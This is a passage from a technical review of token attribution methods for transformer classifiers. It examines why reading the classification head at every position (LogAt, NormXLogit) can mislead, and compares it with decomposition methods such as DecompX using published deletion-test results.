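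logit_c = w_c · (1/n) Σ_i h_i + b_c = (1/n) Σ_i (w_c · h_i + b_c) = (1/n) Σ_i r_c(i)

If four positions have the scores −1, 0, 4 and 1, the logit is their mean, 1. Replacing the third state with one that scores 0 lowers the logit to 0. With a nonlinear pooler, the logit no longer equals the mean of the scores.

With first-token pooling, which *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) describes for BERT, the logit is r_c(1), so replacing every other final state with random numbers would not change the prediction. "Superb" still affects the prediction because attention carries information from its position to the first one. But the twelfth layer takes as input the states from the eleventh, so whatever it does to the state at "superb" does not affect the prediction.

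For these models, the position reading measures similarity rather than causal contribution. A high score at "superb" means that the word's final state resembles pooled states that get a high logit. The word may have supplied the evidence, as Abbasi and colleagues suppose, or attention may have copied it there from other tokens. Conversely, a word that supplied decisive evidence can get a low score if the last layer changes its state.

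The same problem affects *AttCAT*, by Qiang, Pan and colleagues. *AttCAT* assumes that the logit is a linear function of all the final states, and weights each state by the derivative of the logit with respect to that state. With first-token pooling, that derivative is zero at every position except the first, so the last layer's scores are zero for every word. The full method also adds scores from lower layers, where the words' states can still influence the first position.

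Mean pooling avoids this problem and may reduce accuracy only slightly. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) compared pooling methods on Llama-3.2-3B, a text generator fine-tuned as a classifier. On a task with five classes, mean pooling had an F1 score of 0.864 and last-token pooling 0.853. On a task with fourteen classes, where a text can have several labels, mean pooling scored 0.851 and last-token pooling 0.866.

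### Text generators score prefixes

In a text generator, positions cannot attend to later ones, so the final state at position i is the same as if the text had ended there. With last-token pooling, r_c(i) is therefore the logit the classifier would give to the first i tokens, provided the software does not add an end marker before classifying.

Suppose the scores for "superb cast, dull plot" are 2.0 at "superb", 2.1 at "cast", 0.4 at "dull" and 0.3 at "plot", ignoring the comma. The last score, 0.3, is the logit for the whole text. The position reading ranks "cast" first and gives "dull" a positive score, although adding "dull" lowered the logit by 1.7. Differences between successive scores are more informative because each is the exact effect of adding a token to the words before it.

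These differences depend on word order. In "not good", the model processes "not" before "good", so the effect of the negation appears at "good". The classifier was also trained on complete texts, so its logits for fragments may be erratic. If every text starts with the same special token, the score at that position never changes.

With mean pooling in a text generator, the early states contribute to the logit but contain no information about later words. The position reading therefore means something different there than in BERT, where every final state can contain information from the whole text.

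### Recovering a token is not the same as measuring its share

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, tested whether a token can still be identified from its state in BERT. They ran 21,723 tokens from a dataset of sentence pairs through the pretrained model. For each layer, they trained a linear map to predict a token's input embedding from its state, then chose the nearest embedding among the tokens of the same input. This identified 93% of the tokens from their last-layer states. Without a trained map, the states stayed close to their input embeddings up to layer 4, and the share of correct matches then fell steadily.

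To measure how much of a state comes from each token, Brunner and colleagues used gradients. With x_i for the input embedding at position i and h_j for the state at position j, the share is

share of token i in state j = ‖∂h_j/∂x_i‖ / Σ_k ‖∂h_j/∂x_k‖

The numerator measures how strongly the state responds to a small change in the token's embedding, and the denominator sums this response over all tokens. A token's median share of the state at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, another token had a larger share than the position's own token at 30% of positions.

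A share of 10.7% is well above the 1.7% that each token would have if shares were equal, given the average input length of 58 tokens. But nearly nine tenths of the typical final state's sensitivity was to other tokens. The measure describes the effect of tiny changes in the embedding, not of removing a word, and it counts changes in the final state that a classification head would ignore.

The two results are compatible, because a small part of a state can be enough to identify its token. Suppose the first coordinate of every final state holds the sentiment of the whole review, and the second holds a code for the token:

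| Position | Final state | Score with w = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| plot | (2.0, 0.1) | 2.0 |
| superb | (2.0, 0.4) | 2.0 |

The second coordinate identifies each token perfectly, but the head gives it zero weight, so both positions get the same score. Identifiability shows that the state contains information about the token, but the position reading also requires that information to dominate in the direction of the head's weights.

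Results on text generators support the same point. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost surely give different hidden states, so even the last token's state determines the entire prompt in principle. But that state cannot be mainly about every word at once. In practice, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used GPT-2's last-layer states at all positions to recover 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% when the search considered more candidate tokens.

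### Preserved and mixed parts of one layer

The residual connection is the main reason to expect a state to keep its own token. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured its effect in BERT and RoBERTa. They split the output of each attention block, which consists of attention, the residual connection and normalization, into a preserved part from the vector at the same position and a mixed part from all other positions. The mixing ratio compares the lengths of the two parts:

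mixing ratio = ‖mixed‖ / (‖mixed‖ + ‖preserved‖)

The table shows how the average ratio on Wikipedia text falls as the measurement includes more of the block.

| What the measurement includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention weights and a residual connection of equal weight | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Actual vectors from attention and the residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
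| The same, with normalization | 18.8% | 16.2% |

The residual connection carries much longer vectors than attention produces, so a single block changes a state far less than the attention weights suggest. Individual values vary widely around the averages, from 1.3% to 61.3% in BERT-base. The measurement leaves out the feed-forward networks, which can amplify or suppress what attention brought in.

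Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, make the more basic objection that the vector preserved by the residual connection is the output of the layer below, which already contains information from other tokens. A ratio of 18.8% therefore describes what one block adds, not how much context the state contains.

Their own method, value zeroing, covers the whole layer. To measure how much position i depends on token j, they replace token j's value vector with zeros in one layer and recompute the layer's output. The score is the cosine distance between the original and recomputed outputs at position i. The attention weights stay fixed, so the score reflects only the loss of token j's value vector.

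Mohebbi and colleagues tested value zeroing on sentences with a masked word whose grammatical number depends on one other word. In "The pictures of Martha [blank] not disgust Anne", "pictures" determines that the blank is "do", not "does". They combined each method's scores across layers, then compared each token's score with how much the correct word's probability fell when a placeholder replaced that token. For a fine-tuned BERT with 99% accuracy, the rank correlation was 0.31 for value zeroing, −0.07 for attention weights and −0.17 for Kobayashi and colleagues' measure with normalization. Including the feed-forward network evidently matters, but 0.31 is still a weak correlation, and none of the methods reliably shows which tokens drove the output.

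### How mixing compounds over depth

Small amounts of mixing add up. If each of BERT-base's twelve blocks preserved 81.2% of the incoming vector, the part that had never left its position would be

0.812¹² ≈ 0.08

or 8% of the final state. BERT-large has a lower mixing ratio of about 15%, but with 24 layers the same calculation gives 0.85²⁴, or 2%. These are rough estimates, because the lengths of vectors do not combine like percentages, information can leave a position and return, and the feed-forward networks are missing. The 8% is close to the 10.7% that Brunner and colleagues found after layer 12, but the agreement is partly luck. After six layers, the calculation gives 29% and their measurement 14.4%.

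*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) separated each state in GPT-2 Medium into the original embedding and everything the layers had added. The embedding's length stayed at about 3.1, while the added part's length grew from 6.3 near the bottom of the network to 9.7 near the top. The two parts had a cosine similarity of about −0.35, so the layers partly cancelled the embedding. The added part includes what the feed-forward networks computed from the token itself, so not all of it comes from other words.

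Attention rollout estimates the accumulated mixing from the attention weights alone. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the attention matrix W of each layer with the identity matrix I, which stands for the residual connection, and multiply the results:

A_l = 0.5 W_l + 0.5 I

R = A_L · … · A_2 · A_1

Row i of R estimates how much each input token contributes to the final state at position i. In a two-token text where each token always attends equally to itself and the other, each layer keeps 75% of a position's own vector and takes 25% from the other position's. After two layers, a token's share of its own state is 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%. After twelve, it is 50.01%, so both positions contain nearly the same mixture.

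Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, give a precise condition for this convergence. They measure the largest difference between any two rows of R with the Dobrushin coefficient:

κ(R) = ½ max_{i,k} Σ_j |R_ij − R_kj|

κ is 0 if all rows are equal and 1 if two rows have no tokens in common. In the two-token example, it halves with every layer. Biccari and colleagues prove that each row differs from the average row by at most 2κ(d − 1)/d, summed over all d tokens. If κ is small, rollout therefore attributes every final state to nearly the same mixture of tokens. Depth alone does not guarantee a small κ, since positions that attended only to themselves would never mix. κ did fall with depth in the models Biccari and colleagues trained to predict people's age from blood chemistry. Those models use mean pooling and a linear head, but their tokens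 are measurements, not words.

Rollout has a mixed record as an explanation. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They ranked the tokens by several methods and compared each ranking with the effect of replacing each token with a placeholder. The correlation was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for the last layer's attention weights. For a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, they compared the rankings with input gradients instead, and the correlation was only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for attention weights.

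Rollout's equal weighting overstates mixing in BERT. Kobayashi and colleagues measured 18.8% per block, compared with the roughly 48.6% that rollout assumes. In text generators, more positions can attend to early tokens than to late ones, which biases rollout towards the start of the text. Multiplying other per-layer scores in this way can also fail numerically. In *SkipPLUS*, Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) found that on one image transformer it left all scores close to zero and ranked image regions worse than chance.

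Rollout also does not use the head. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout estimates the flow into the classification token regardless of which class has the highest logit, so "superb" and "dull" can get equal scores in the same review. The position reading uses the class weights but does not track where the information came from. The vector decomposition of Modarressi and colleagues uses the class weights and also tracks where the information came from.

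### What fine-tuning does to the last layers

Most of these measurements used pretrained models. BERT's pretraining favors preserving tokens, because the model has to reproduce some of the unmasked words as well as fill in the masked ones. Fine-tuning with first-token pooling removes that requirement.

Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, examined a BERT fine-tuned on IMDB film reviews. In one review, they compared the state at the word "ashamed" with every embedding in the vocabulary. "Ashamed" was the closest match up to layer 9 and second to the separator token at layer 10. At layer 12, the five closest were the separator, "2005", "courses", "1985" and "productive". Many other positions in the review had the unrelated word "scenery" as their closest match. These final states no longer resemble the embeddings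 of their own tokens, though a trained linear map might still recover the words, as it did for Brunner and colleagues.

The final states of different tokens can also become similar, which researchers call over-smoothing. *Revisiting Over-smoothing in BERT from the Perspective of Graph* (2022) reports an average cosine similarity above 0.9 between tokens' last-layer states in RoBERTa and ALBERT models fine-tuned to answer questions. *PoWER-BERT* (2020) finds that similarity also rises with depth in a BERT sentiment classifier, and concludes that the model could derive its prediction from any final state. That would explain why a head trained on the first position gives sensible logits at other positions, but it suggests that those logits reflect the whole review more than the individual word.

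A ranking can still be meaningful when the final states are very similar. If they all share a large component, it adds the same amount to every position's score and leaves the order unchanged. The remaining differences may still reflect the tokens. Training a classifier at every position might strengthen these differences, and *MOOSComp* (2025) provides some evidence for this. In a model trained to label each token as worth keeping or not, it found less over-smoothing in the later layers than before this training, although the two classes of token remained very similar in the last layer.

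The most direct recent evidence comes from *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026), a study of Laya, a classifier built on a newer encoder, the 28-layer ModernBERT-large. Laya chooses between answer options, each with a name and a description, and reads each option's score from a marker token in front of it. Khan and colleagues swapped the names between descriptions, which lowered accuracy from 90.3% to 26.6%. They then copied states from the original run into the swapped run at a single layer. The table shows how much of the correct option's lead over its best rival this restored (1 means all of it), on the two sets of questions they used to select components.

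| States copied | Layer 12 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name tokens | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Markers | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Up to layer 15, repairing the names restored nearly all of the lead. By layer 24, it had no effect, because the information had already reached the markers. Two other sets of questions showed the same pattern. The names' states therefore became irrelevant well before the last layer, but a position reading would score them only after that point. Laya's head contains two transformer layers, so it could still have used those states, but it did not. The texts were synthetic and all the models shared one architecture, so this may happen at a different layer in other classifiers.

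### Positions that hold information from elsewhere

Some positions, called attention sinks, attract attention regardless of what their token means. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), BERT's deeper layers consistently direct much of their attention to the classification and separator tokens. In text generators, the sink is often the first token. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) also found weaker sinks across eleven model families. These mostly arise in the middle layers and may last for only some of the layers above.

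Attention sinks depend partly on the training objective. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) trained the same eight-layer transformer with two objectives. The first token received 31.6% of the attention when the model had to predict at every position, and 4.9% when it had to produce only the final answer. A classifier also needs to produce only a final answer, but one built on a text generator starts from weights trained to predict at every position, so it may inherit the sink.

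*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) distinguishes two roles a sink can play by the length of its value vector. A "no-op" sink has a very short value vector, so it absorbs attention but passes on almost nothing. Rollout uses only the attention weights, so it overstates this sink's influence. A "broadcast" sink has a longer value vector and sends the same content to many positions. In image transformers with registers (extra tokens that correspond to no part of the image), the registers take over both roles.

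The position reading gives every sink a score, even though a no-op sink may have had no effect on the prediction. A broadcast sink causes a different error, because its content raises or lowers the scores of unrelated words. Leaving special tokens out of the ranking removes their own scores, but the content they added to other positions still affects the scores there.

Ordinary tokens can also store information about their neighbours. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found that language models collect sentiment at commas, full stops and some nouns that express no sentiment themselves. In some tests, these positions mattered at least as much as the phrases before them. A position reading that ranks the comma first in "a superb, moving film" may therefore be correct about where the model stored the phrase's sentiment. But deleting the comma would leave "superb"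 in the text, and the model could store the same sentiment at another position.

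## Deletion tests of the head read at each position

Mixing and pooling are reasons to doubt the position reading. Abbasi and colleagues tested its rankings on trained classifiers, using deletion tests on three models and four datasets. Removing the tokens that the position reading ranks highest usually lowers a classifier's confidence more than removing those that gradient methods choose. When only the top-ranked tokens remain, though, the reading is sometimes no better than chance. On BERT it also scores below vector decomposition, which applies the same head to different vectors.

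### LogAt and NormXLogit

For a classifier, LogAt is the position reading for the predicted class c, computed with the complete head:

LogAt(i) = head_c(h_i)

A regression model outputs a single number, such as a similarity rating, so it has no predicted class. For such models, LogAt is the distance between the output at the token's position and the model's actual prediction, which comes from the classification token's final state:

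LogAt(i) = |head(h_i) − head(h_CLS)|

NormXLogit multiplies either score by the length of the token's input embedding:

NormXLogit(i) = ‖e_i‖ · LogAt(i)

The case for LogAt was that the classification token's final state should resemble those of the tokens that mattered most. The regression formula doesn't follow from this, because it gives zero to a token whose output equals the prediction and the highest scores to the tokens whose outputs differ most from the prediction. If resemblance indicates importance, the order should be reversed.

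Abbasi and colleagues point to the link between an embedding's length and a word's rarity. They also argue that attention adds vectors, so longer vectors should contribute more to the sum. This second argument is weaker for models such as Llama 2, where normalization rescales every vector before attention uses it.

Multiplying by the length also makes the ranking depend on an arbitrary constant. Suppose "superb" has a logit of 2.0 and an embedding of length 1.0, while "luminous" has a logit of 1.5 and an embedding of length 1.5. NormXLogit ranks "luminous" first, by 2.25 to 2.0. Lowering the constant b_c of every class by 1 changes neither the probabilities nor LogAt's ranking, but it reduces the logits to 1.0 and 0.5, so NormXLogit now ranks "superb" first, by 1.0 to 0.75.

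### Removing the top-ranked tokens

Abbasi and colleagues used fine-tuned versions of BERT, DeBERTa and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Three of the datasets are for classification. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, MNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence implies or contradicts another, and QNLI tests whether it can tell if a sentence answers a question. They removed the top 10% of tokens, then the top 20%, and so on up to 90%, and averaged the fall in the predicted class's probability. They masked tokens for BERT and DeBERTa but deleted them for Llama 2, which has no mask token.

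The table shows comprehensiveness scores (higher is better). The "norm" column gives the scores when tokens are ranked by the length of their embeddings, without using the head. DecompX, the vector decomposition of Modarressi and colleagues, was available only for BERT.

| Model and dataset | Random | Integrated gradients | Norm | LogAt | NormXLogit | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 0.245 | 0.367 | 0.311 | 0.364 | 0.423 | 0.574 |
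| BERT, MNLI | 0.361 | 0.466 | 0.393 | 0.566 | 0.556 | 0.585 |
| BERT, QNLI | 0.273 | 0.364 | 0.304 | 0.394 | 0.402 | 0.460 |
| DeBERTa, SST-2 | 0.266 | 0.346 | 0.360 | 0.377 | 0.386 | – |
| DeBERTa, MNLI | 0.445 | 0.571 | 0.473 | 0.548 | 0.566 | – |
| DeBERTa, QNLI | 0.306 | 0.381 | 0.339 | 0.435 | 0.474 | – |
| Llama 2, SST-2 | 0.256 | 0.220 | 0.299 | 0.341 | 0.341 | – |
| Llama 2, MNLI | 0.421 | 0.448 | 0.420 | 0.518 | 0.519 | – |
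| Llama 2, QNLI | 0.284 | 0.336 | 0.272 | 0.378 | 0.363 | – |

LogAt beats the random ranking in all nine cases and beats integrated gradients in seven. The final states therefore contain some information about which tokens matter, despite the mixing. NormXLogit beats integrated gradients in eight cases. For BERT on SST-2, its lead comes entirely from the embedding norm rather than the head, since LogAt alone does about as well as integrated gradients. In the other eight cases, the norm raises or lowers LogAt's score by less than 0.04.

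DecompX has the highest score in all three BERT cases. LogAt achieves 92% of DecompX's improvement over the random ranking on MNLI, 65% on QNLI and 36% on SST-2.

The gradient methods might have done better if Abbasi and colleagues had kept the sign of their scores. Without the sign, both "superb" and "dull" can rank near the top in a positive review, and removing "dull" raises the probability of "positive". LogAt and DecompX keep the sign, which may explain part of their lead. With Llama 2 on SST-2, all three gradient methods scored below random, so beating them there is weak evidence for LogAt.

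Since LogAt scores prefixes of the text on Llama 2, ranking tokens by position alone would be a useful control there.

### A similarity task with contradictory results

The fourth dataset, STS-B, contains pairs of sentences that people rated for similarity from 0 to 5. The model outputs a rating rather than class probabilities, so Abbasi and colleagues computed the correlation between its ratings of the damaged texts and the human ratings. Removing important tokens should reduce this correlation, so a lower value is better.

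| Ranking | BERT | DeBERTa | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.457 | 0.430 | 0.283 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.370 | 0.227 | 0.237 |
| Norm | 0.321 | 0.199 | 0.251 |
| LogAt | 0.313 | 0.423 | 0.167 |
| NormXLogit | 0.281 | 0.320 | 0.233 |
| DecompX, without the head | 0.336 | – | – |

On DeBERTa, LogAt performs almost the same as a random order, and the embedding norm alone does better than every other method. Multiplying LogAt by the norm gives a worse ranking than the norm alone. On Llama 2, LogAt has the best score, and multiplying it by the norm makes the score worse. A method that does well on one classifier may therefore do poorly on another, even on the same data.

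Abbasi and colleagues attribute the norm's success to the dataset, whose sentences are short and often begin alike. Their similarity therefore tends to depend on rarer words near the end, which have embeddings with large norms. This explains why the norm works but not why LogAt fails on DeBERTa. The reversed logic of the regression formula may contribute to that failure, although the same formula did well on the other two models.

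NormXLogit's win over DecompX on this task is weaker evidence than it looks, because Abbasi and colleagues ran DecompX without a head. They reasoned that a regression model has no classification head, and ranked tokens by the length of their decomposed vectors instead. But the model does have a regression head, which LogAt uses, and Modarressi and colleagues note that DecompX can also carry vectors through the heads used for other tasks.

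### Keeping only the top-ranked tokens

Sufficiency is much less favourable to LogAt. The table shows the BERT results from the paper's appendix (lower is better).

| Dataset | Random | Integrated gradients | LogAt | NormXLogit | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.241 | 0.165 | 0.189 | 0.171 | 0.064 |
| MNLI | 0.362 | 0.221 | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.157 |
| QNLI | 0.272 | 0.163 | 0.268 | 0.265 | 0.109 |

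On MNLI, LogAt nearly matches DecompX on comprehensiveness, but its sufficiency is slightly worse than random. Across the nine combinations of model and classification task, LogAt does worse than random in three and beats integrated gradients in only two, both with Llama 2.

Abbasi and colleagues explain that tokens in a transformer often matter through their interaction with the surrounding text. In their view, NormXLogit finds tokens that are necessary in context but can't support the prediction without it. This is plausible for a word like "not", but it can't be the whole explanation, because the top tokens from DecompX and integrated gradients preserve the prediction far better on the same BERT models, where context matters just as much.

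The type of task may be part of the reason. LogAt beats random on sufficiency for all three models on SST-2, the only dataset with single sentences. Its failures all come from tasks with two texts. If attention makes the final states within one sentence similar, LogAt may rank most of that sentence's tokens above the other's. The model can't compare the sentences when either is missing, so removing the top tokens and keeping only the top tokens would both hurt its predictions. LogAt would then have good comprehensiveness and poor sufficiency. The results for Llama 2 on STS-B fit this pattern. Removing LogAt's top tokens lowers the correlation to 0.167, and keeping only those tokens lowers it to 0.123, compared with 0.347 for random tokens. Counting how many of the top tokens come from each sentence would test this explanation.

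### Finding the word that determines the grammar

In another experiment, Abbasi and colleagues used sentences where a grammatical rule identifies the decisive word. In "The sister of doctors writes", the singular "sister" requires "writes" instead of "write". They took five types of sentence from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in grammaticality, masked a word such as "writes", and had RoBERTa predict it. The head that makes this prediction has a weight vector for every vocabulary entry. They applied it to the states after each layer and checked whether "sister" got a high score for the word "writes".

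At almost every layer of the fine-tuned RoBERTa, NormXLogit gave the decisive word a larger share of the total score than value zeroing and two other measures of mixing did. In the upper layers, the decisive word's LogAt score matched the evidence better for the correct form and worse for the incorrect one.

LogAt worked best, however, when applied to the word "plural", which was not the word the model had to predict. Average precision, which is 1 if the decisive word always ranks first, reached 0.50 at layer 7, compared with 0.35 for ranking by embedding norm alone. Abbasi and colleagues suggest that "plural" does well because all five sentence types involve grammatical number. If so, LogAt detects that a state contains information about number, whether or not that information led to the prediction. The word-predicting head is also better suited to being read at each position than a classification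 head, because pretraining applied it at many positions.

### Speed, and the omission of LIME and SHAP

LogAt and NormXLogit need only one ordinary run of the model. On BERT with 512 tokens, NormXLogit took 0.36 seconds per text, compared with 1.79 for integrated gradients and 2.36 for DecompX. With 40 tokens, NormXLogit was hardly faster than DecompX (0.36 against 0.39 seconds). The methods differ most in memory use. A 48-gigabyte graphics card could process 750 long texts at once with NormXLogit, two with integrated gradients and one with DecompX. In batches of 750, NormXLogit took 0.0005 seconds per text.

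The comparison leaves out LIME and SHAP because, according to Abbasi and colleagues, gradient methods give more faithful results. Modarressi and colleagues give a similar reason, citing a 2020 comparison of attribution methods.

Other tests only partly support this. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Local Interpretation of Transformer Based on Linear Decomposition*, deleted the top 20% of tokens from texts classified by RoBERTa. On SST-2, the probability of the predicted class fell by 37.4 points for LIME, 43.6 for integrated gradients and 53.3 for leave-one-out. On the longer IMDB reviews, it fell by 19.1, 30.6 and 59.7 points. LIME did worse than integrated gradients, which fits the argument, but leave-one-out, the simplest deletion method, did better than both.

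LIME's poor result may not be typical either. It took about as long as leave-one-out, which suggests it had few model runs to fit its weights. In Delaunay's audit of decision models, LIME and KernelSHAP beat leave-one-out on comprehensiveness in log-odds, scoring 4.80 and 4.71 against 4.14 on e-SNLI. SHAP was also among the best methods in the SLALOM comparison.

Better reasons for omitting methods based on deletion are the compute they require and their advantage in a deletion test. The table includes a strong competitor, DecompX, on BERT but none on DeBERTa or Llama 2, so for those two models it can't show how far NormXLogit is from the best ranking available.

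### How DecompX carries each token to the head

DecompX splits the state x_i at each position i into parts that always add up to x_i, with one part x_i←k for each input token k. At the input, x_i←i is the token's own embedding and all other parts are zero. DecompX then repeats the model's calculations on the parts.

For each attention operation, it takes the weights α_ij from the ordinary run and moves the parts in the same proportions:

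z_i←k = Σ_j α_ij x_j←k W

The sum over j adds up token k's parts from every position, so information that reaches position i through a third position is still attributed to token k. The residual connection adds x_i←k to z_i←k. Normalization subtracts each part's own mean, divides every part by the standard deviation of the whole vector, and multiplies by the learned gains.

The feed-forward network is harder to split because of its nonlinear function f. If the parts entering a hidden unit add up to a, DecompX multiplies each part by f(a)/a, so the results add up to f(a), the unit's true output. The constant terms in each layer belong to no token, so DecompX divides each term among the parts in proportion to the absolute value of each part's dot product with that term.

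After the last layer, the parts of the classification token's state pass through the pooler and the head in the same way, which gives each token one score per class.

The earlier example, in which half of the embedding of "dull" moved into the state at "plot", shows the difference from the position reading.

| Word | Position reading | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| dull | −1.4 | −1.4 − 0.7 = −2.1 |
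| plot | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| superb | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| cast | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Both columns add up to the same logit (apart from the constant 0.1), but only the decomposition correctly predicts that removing "dull" raises the logit by 2.1.

In their own tests on BERT, Modarressi and colleagues masked the top-ranked tokens and averaged the fall in probability. DecompX scored 0.627 on SST-2 against 0.340 for integrated gradients, 0.703 against 0.579 on MNLI, 0.453 against 0.381 on QNLI, and 0.612 against 0.445 on HateXplain, a dataset of hate speech. When they kept only the 10% of tokens ranked highest, accuracy on SST-2 fell from 92.9% by 2.6 points with DecompX and by 15.6 points with the best gradient method. For the gradient baselines, they scored each token by the length of its gradient vector, so these scores have no sign either.

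They also removed components of DecompX one at a time to see which ones mattered:

| Version | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| Without constant terms | 0.635 | 0.705 | 0.437 | 0.615 |
| Without feed-forward networks | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| Without the head | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |

Leaving out the head reduces the faithfulness of DecompX's explanations the most on all four datasets. Without the head, DecompX ranks tokens by the length of their decomposed vectors, which cannot distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. The loss is greatest on SST-2, where it matters most whether a word counts for or against a class. The head's weights are therefore very informative when DecompX applies them to the right vectors.

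### An exact sum with approximate shares

Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, developed a similar method for text generators. They write the logits at position i as

z_i = Σ_k z_i←k + b_i

where z_i←k is token k's contribution and b_i collects everything that comes from the model's constant terms. They call the decomposition exact because the right-hand side always equals the model's output.

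The two methods handle attention and normalization the same way but treat the nonlinear functions differently. DecompX replaces each function with a line through the origin, whereas Oh and Schuler use its tangent at the actual input and put the tangent's intercept into b_i. Suppose a tanh unit, like those in BERT's pooler, receives 1.5 from "superb" and 0.5 from "cast". Its output is tanh(2), or 0.96.

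| Rule | superb | cast | Constant term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line through the origin | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Tangent | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.82 |

Both rows add up to 0.96, apart from rounding. Removing "superb" would lower the unit's output to tanh(0.5), or 0.46. Neither rule predicts this fall of 0.50. An exact sum doesn't determine the individual shares or guarantee that they match the effects of deletion.

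Oh and Schuler measure a token's importance by subtracting its contribution from the logits and recording the change in the next word's log-probability. On a 125-million-parameter OPT language model, this measure correlated only weakly with attention weights and gradient norms. They note that the gradient of the log-probability approaches zero when the model is nearly certain, so gradient norms understate the importance of every token in a confident prediction. Words that often occur with the predicted word, as "wedding" does with "groom", tended to score highest. The study did not include deletion tests or classifiers, so it supports the algebra more than the faithfulness of the rankings.

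Both methods also treat the attention weights as fixed, which is an approximation. In the SLALOM example "not good", the contributions are then ¾ × (−1) = −0.75 for "not" and ¼ × 2 = +0.5 for "good". With fixed weights, deleting "not" would raise the score by 0.75, but it actually raises it by 2.25 because "good" then gets all the weight.

Yang and colleagues tested how much this matters. Their decomposition also fixes the attention weights and the scale of the normalization, so they ran integrated gradients with and without the gradient that passes through those quantities. Blocking it improved the deletion score from 43.6 to 45.6 on SST-2 and from 30.6 to 46.1 on IMDB. On SST-2, the gradient that reached the input through the fixed quantities had an average length of 0.0006, compared with 10.35 for the gradient through the rest of the network. For a translation model the two were much closer,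 at 2.26 and 15.05. Fixing the attention weights therefore seems less harmful for sentiment classifiers, although a gradient only describes the effect of small changes, and deleting a word is a large change.

Results on grammatical tests are less consistent. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tests whether attribution methods find the subject that determines a verb's number. It compares LRP, which treats the attention weights as constants, with AttnLRP, which also assigns credit through them. The score is the average of one divided by the subject's rank, so 1 is perfect.

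| Model | LRP | AttnLRP | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.637 | 0.705 | 0.718 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.706 | 0.634 | 0.551 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.533 | 0.814 | 0.366 |

Including attention helps on BERT and Llama but hurts on GPT-2, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why. On BERT, the gradient norm did slightly better than both decompositions. The comparison did not include DecompX, but it is a reason not to assume that its lead in deletion tests on BERT would carry over to other models and tests.

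### Whether the weights or the vectors are at fault

The subtitle of the NormXLogit paper is "The Head-on-Top Never Lies". This is true for the pooled vector, because the head's weights produce the logit from it. Errors arise when a reading applies the same weights to a vector that was not the head's input.

Once a decomposition has fixed the attention weights, the normalization and the slopes of the nonlinear functions, the network is linear for that one text. Leaving the constant terms aside, a matrix M_k describes everything that happens to token k's embedding on its way to the pooled vector, and the token's contribution can be written in two ways:

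w · (M_k e_k) = (M_kᵀ w) · e_k

The left-hand side applies the original head to the transformed token, as DecompX does, while the right-hand side applies a transformed head to the original token. In the mixing example, "dull" reached the logit at 1.5 times its original strength, so its correct weight vector is (4.5, −1.5) instead of (3, −1). The dot product of that vector with the embedding of "dull", (−0.3, 0.5), is −2.1, as in the table. The vocabulary reading uses w for every token in every text, which is correct only if M_k never changes the result.

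*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) carries the output weights for an answer backwards through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and takes their dot product with each token's embedding. It had the best deletion scores among the methods compared on factual prompts, reading comprehension and IMDB reviews.

An experiment in *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing the position reading with decomposition while keeping the classifier's weights fixed. DePass extends decomposition to text generators such as Llama. It fixes each hidden unit's output and divides it among the tokens with a softmax over their contributions to the unit's input. The experiment used prompts containing false information and a linear classifier trained to detect untruthful content from a model's hidden states. An earlier method, TACS, hides the tokens whose own states the classifier classifies as untruthful,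 which is a position reading at an intermediate layer. DePass hides the tokens that contributed most to the untruthful score, even if attention moved their content to other positions. Both methods hid the same number of tokens.

With Llama-2-7B on a dataset of factual statements, the false information lowered accuracy from 57.5% to 10.2%. Hiding tokens with TACS raised it to 25.7%, and DePass raised it to 43.1%. DePass did better in ten of twelve combinations of model and dataset, and the exceptions were both Qwen2 models on multiple-choice questions. This supports tracing the vectors, though the experiment measured whether the model recovered the right answer, not whether the rankings explained the classifier's own score. In ordinary deletion tests on Llama-2-13B, DePass had higher comprehensiveness than gradient and attention methods but about the same sufficiency.

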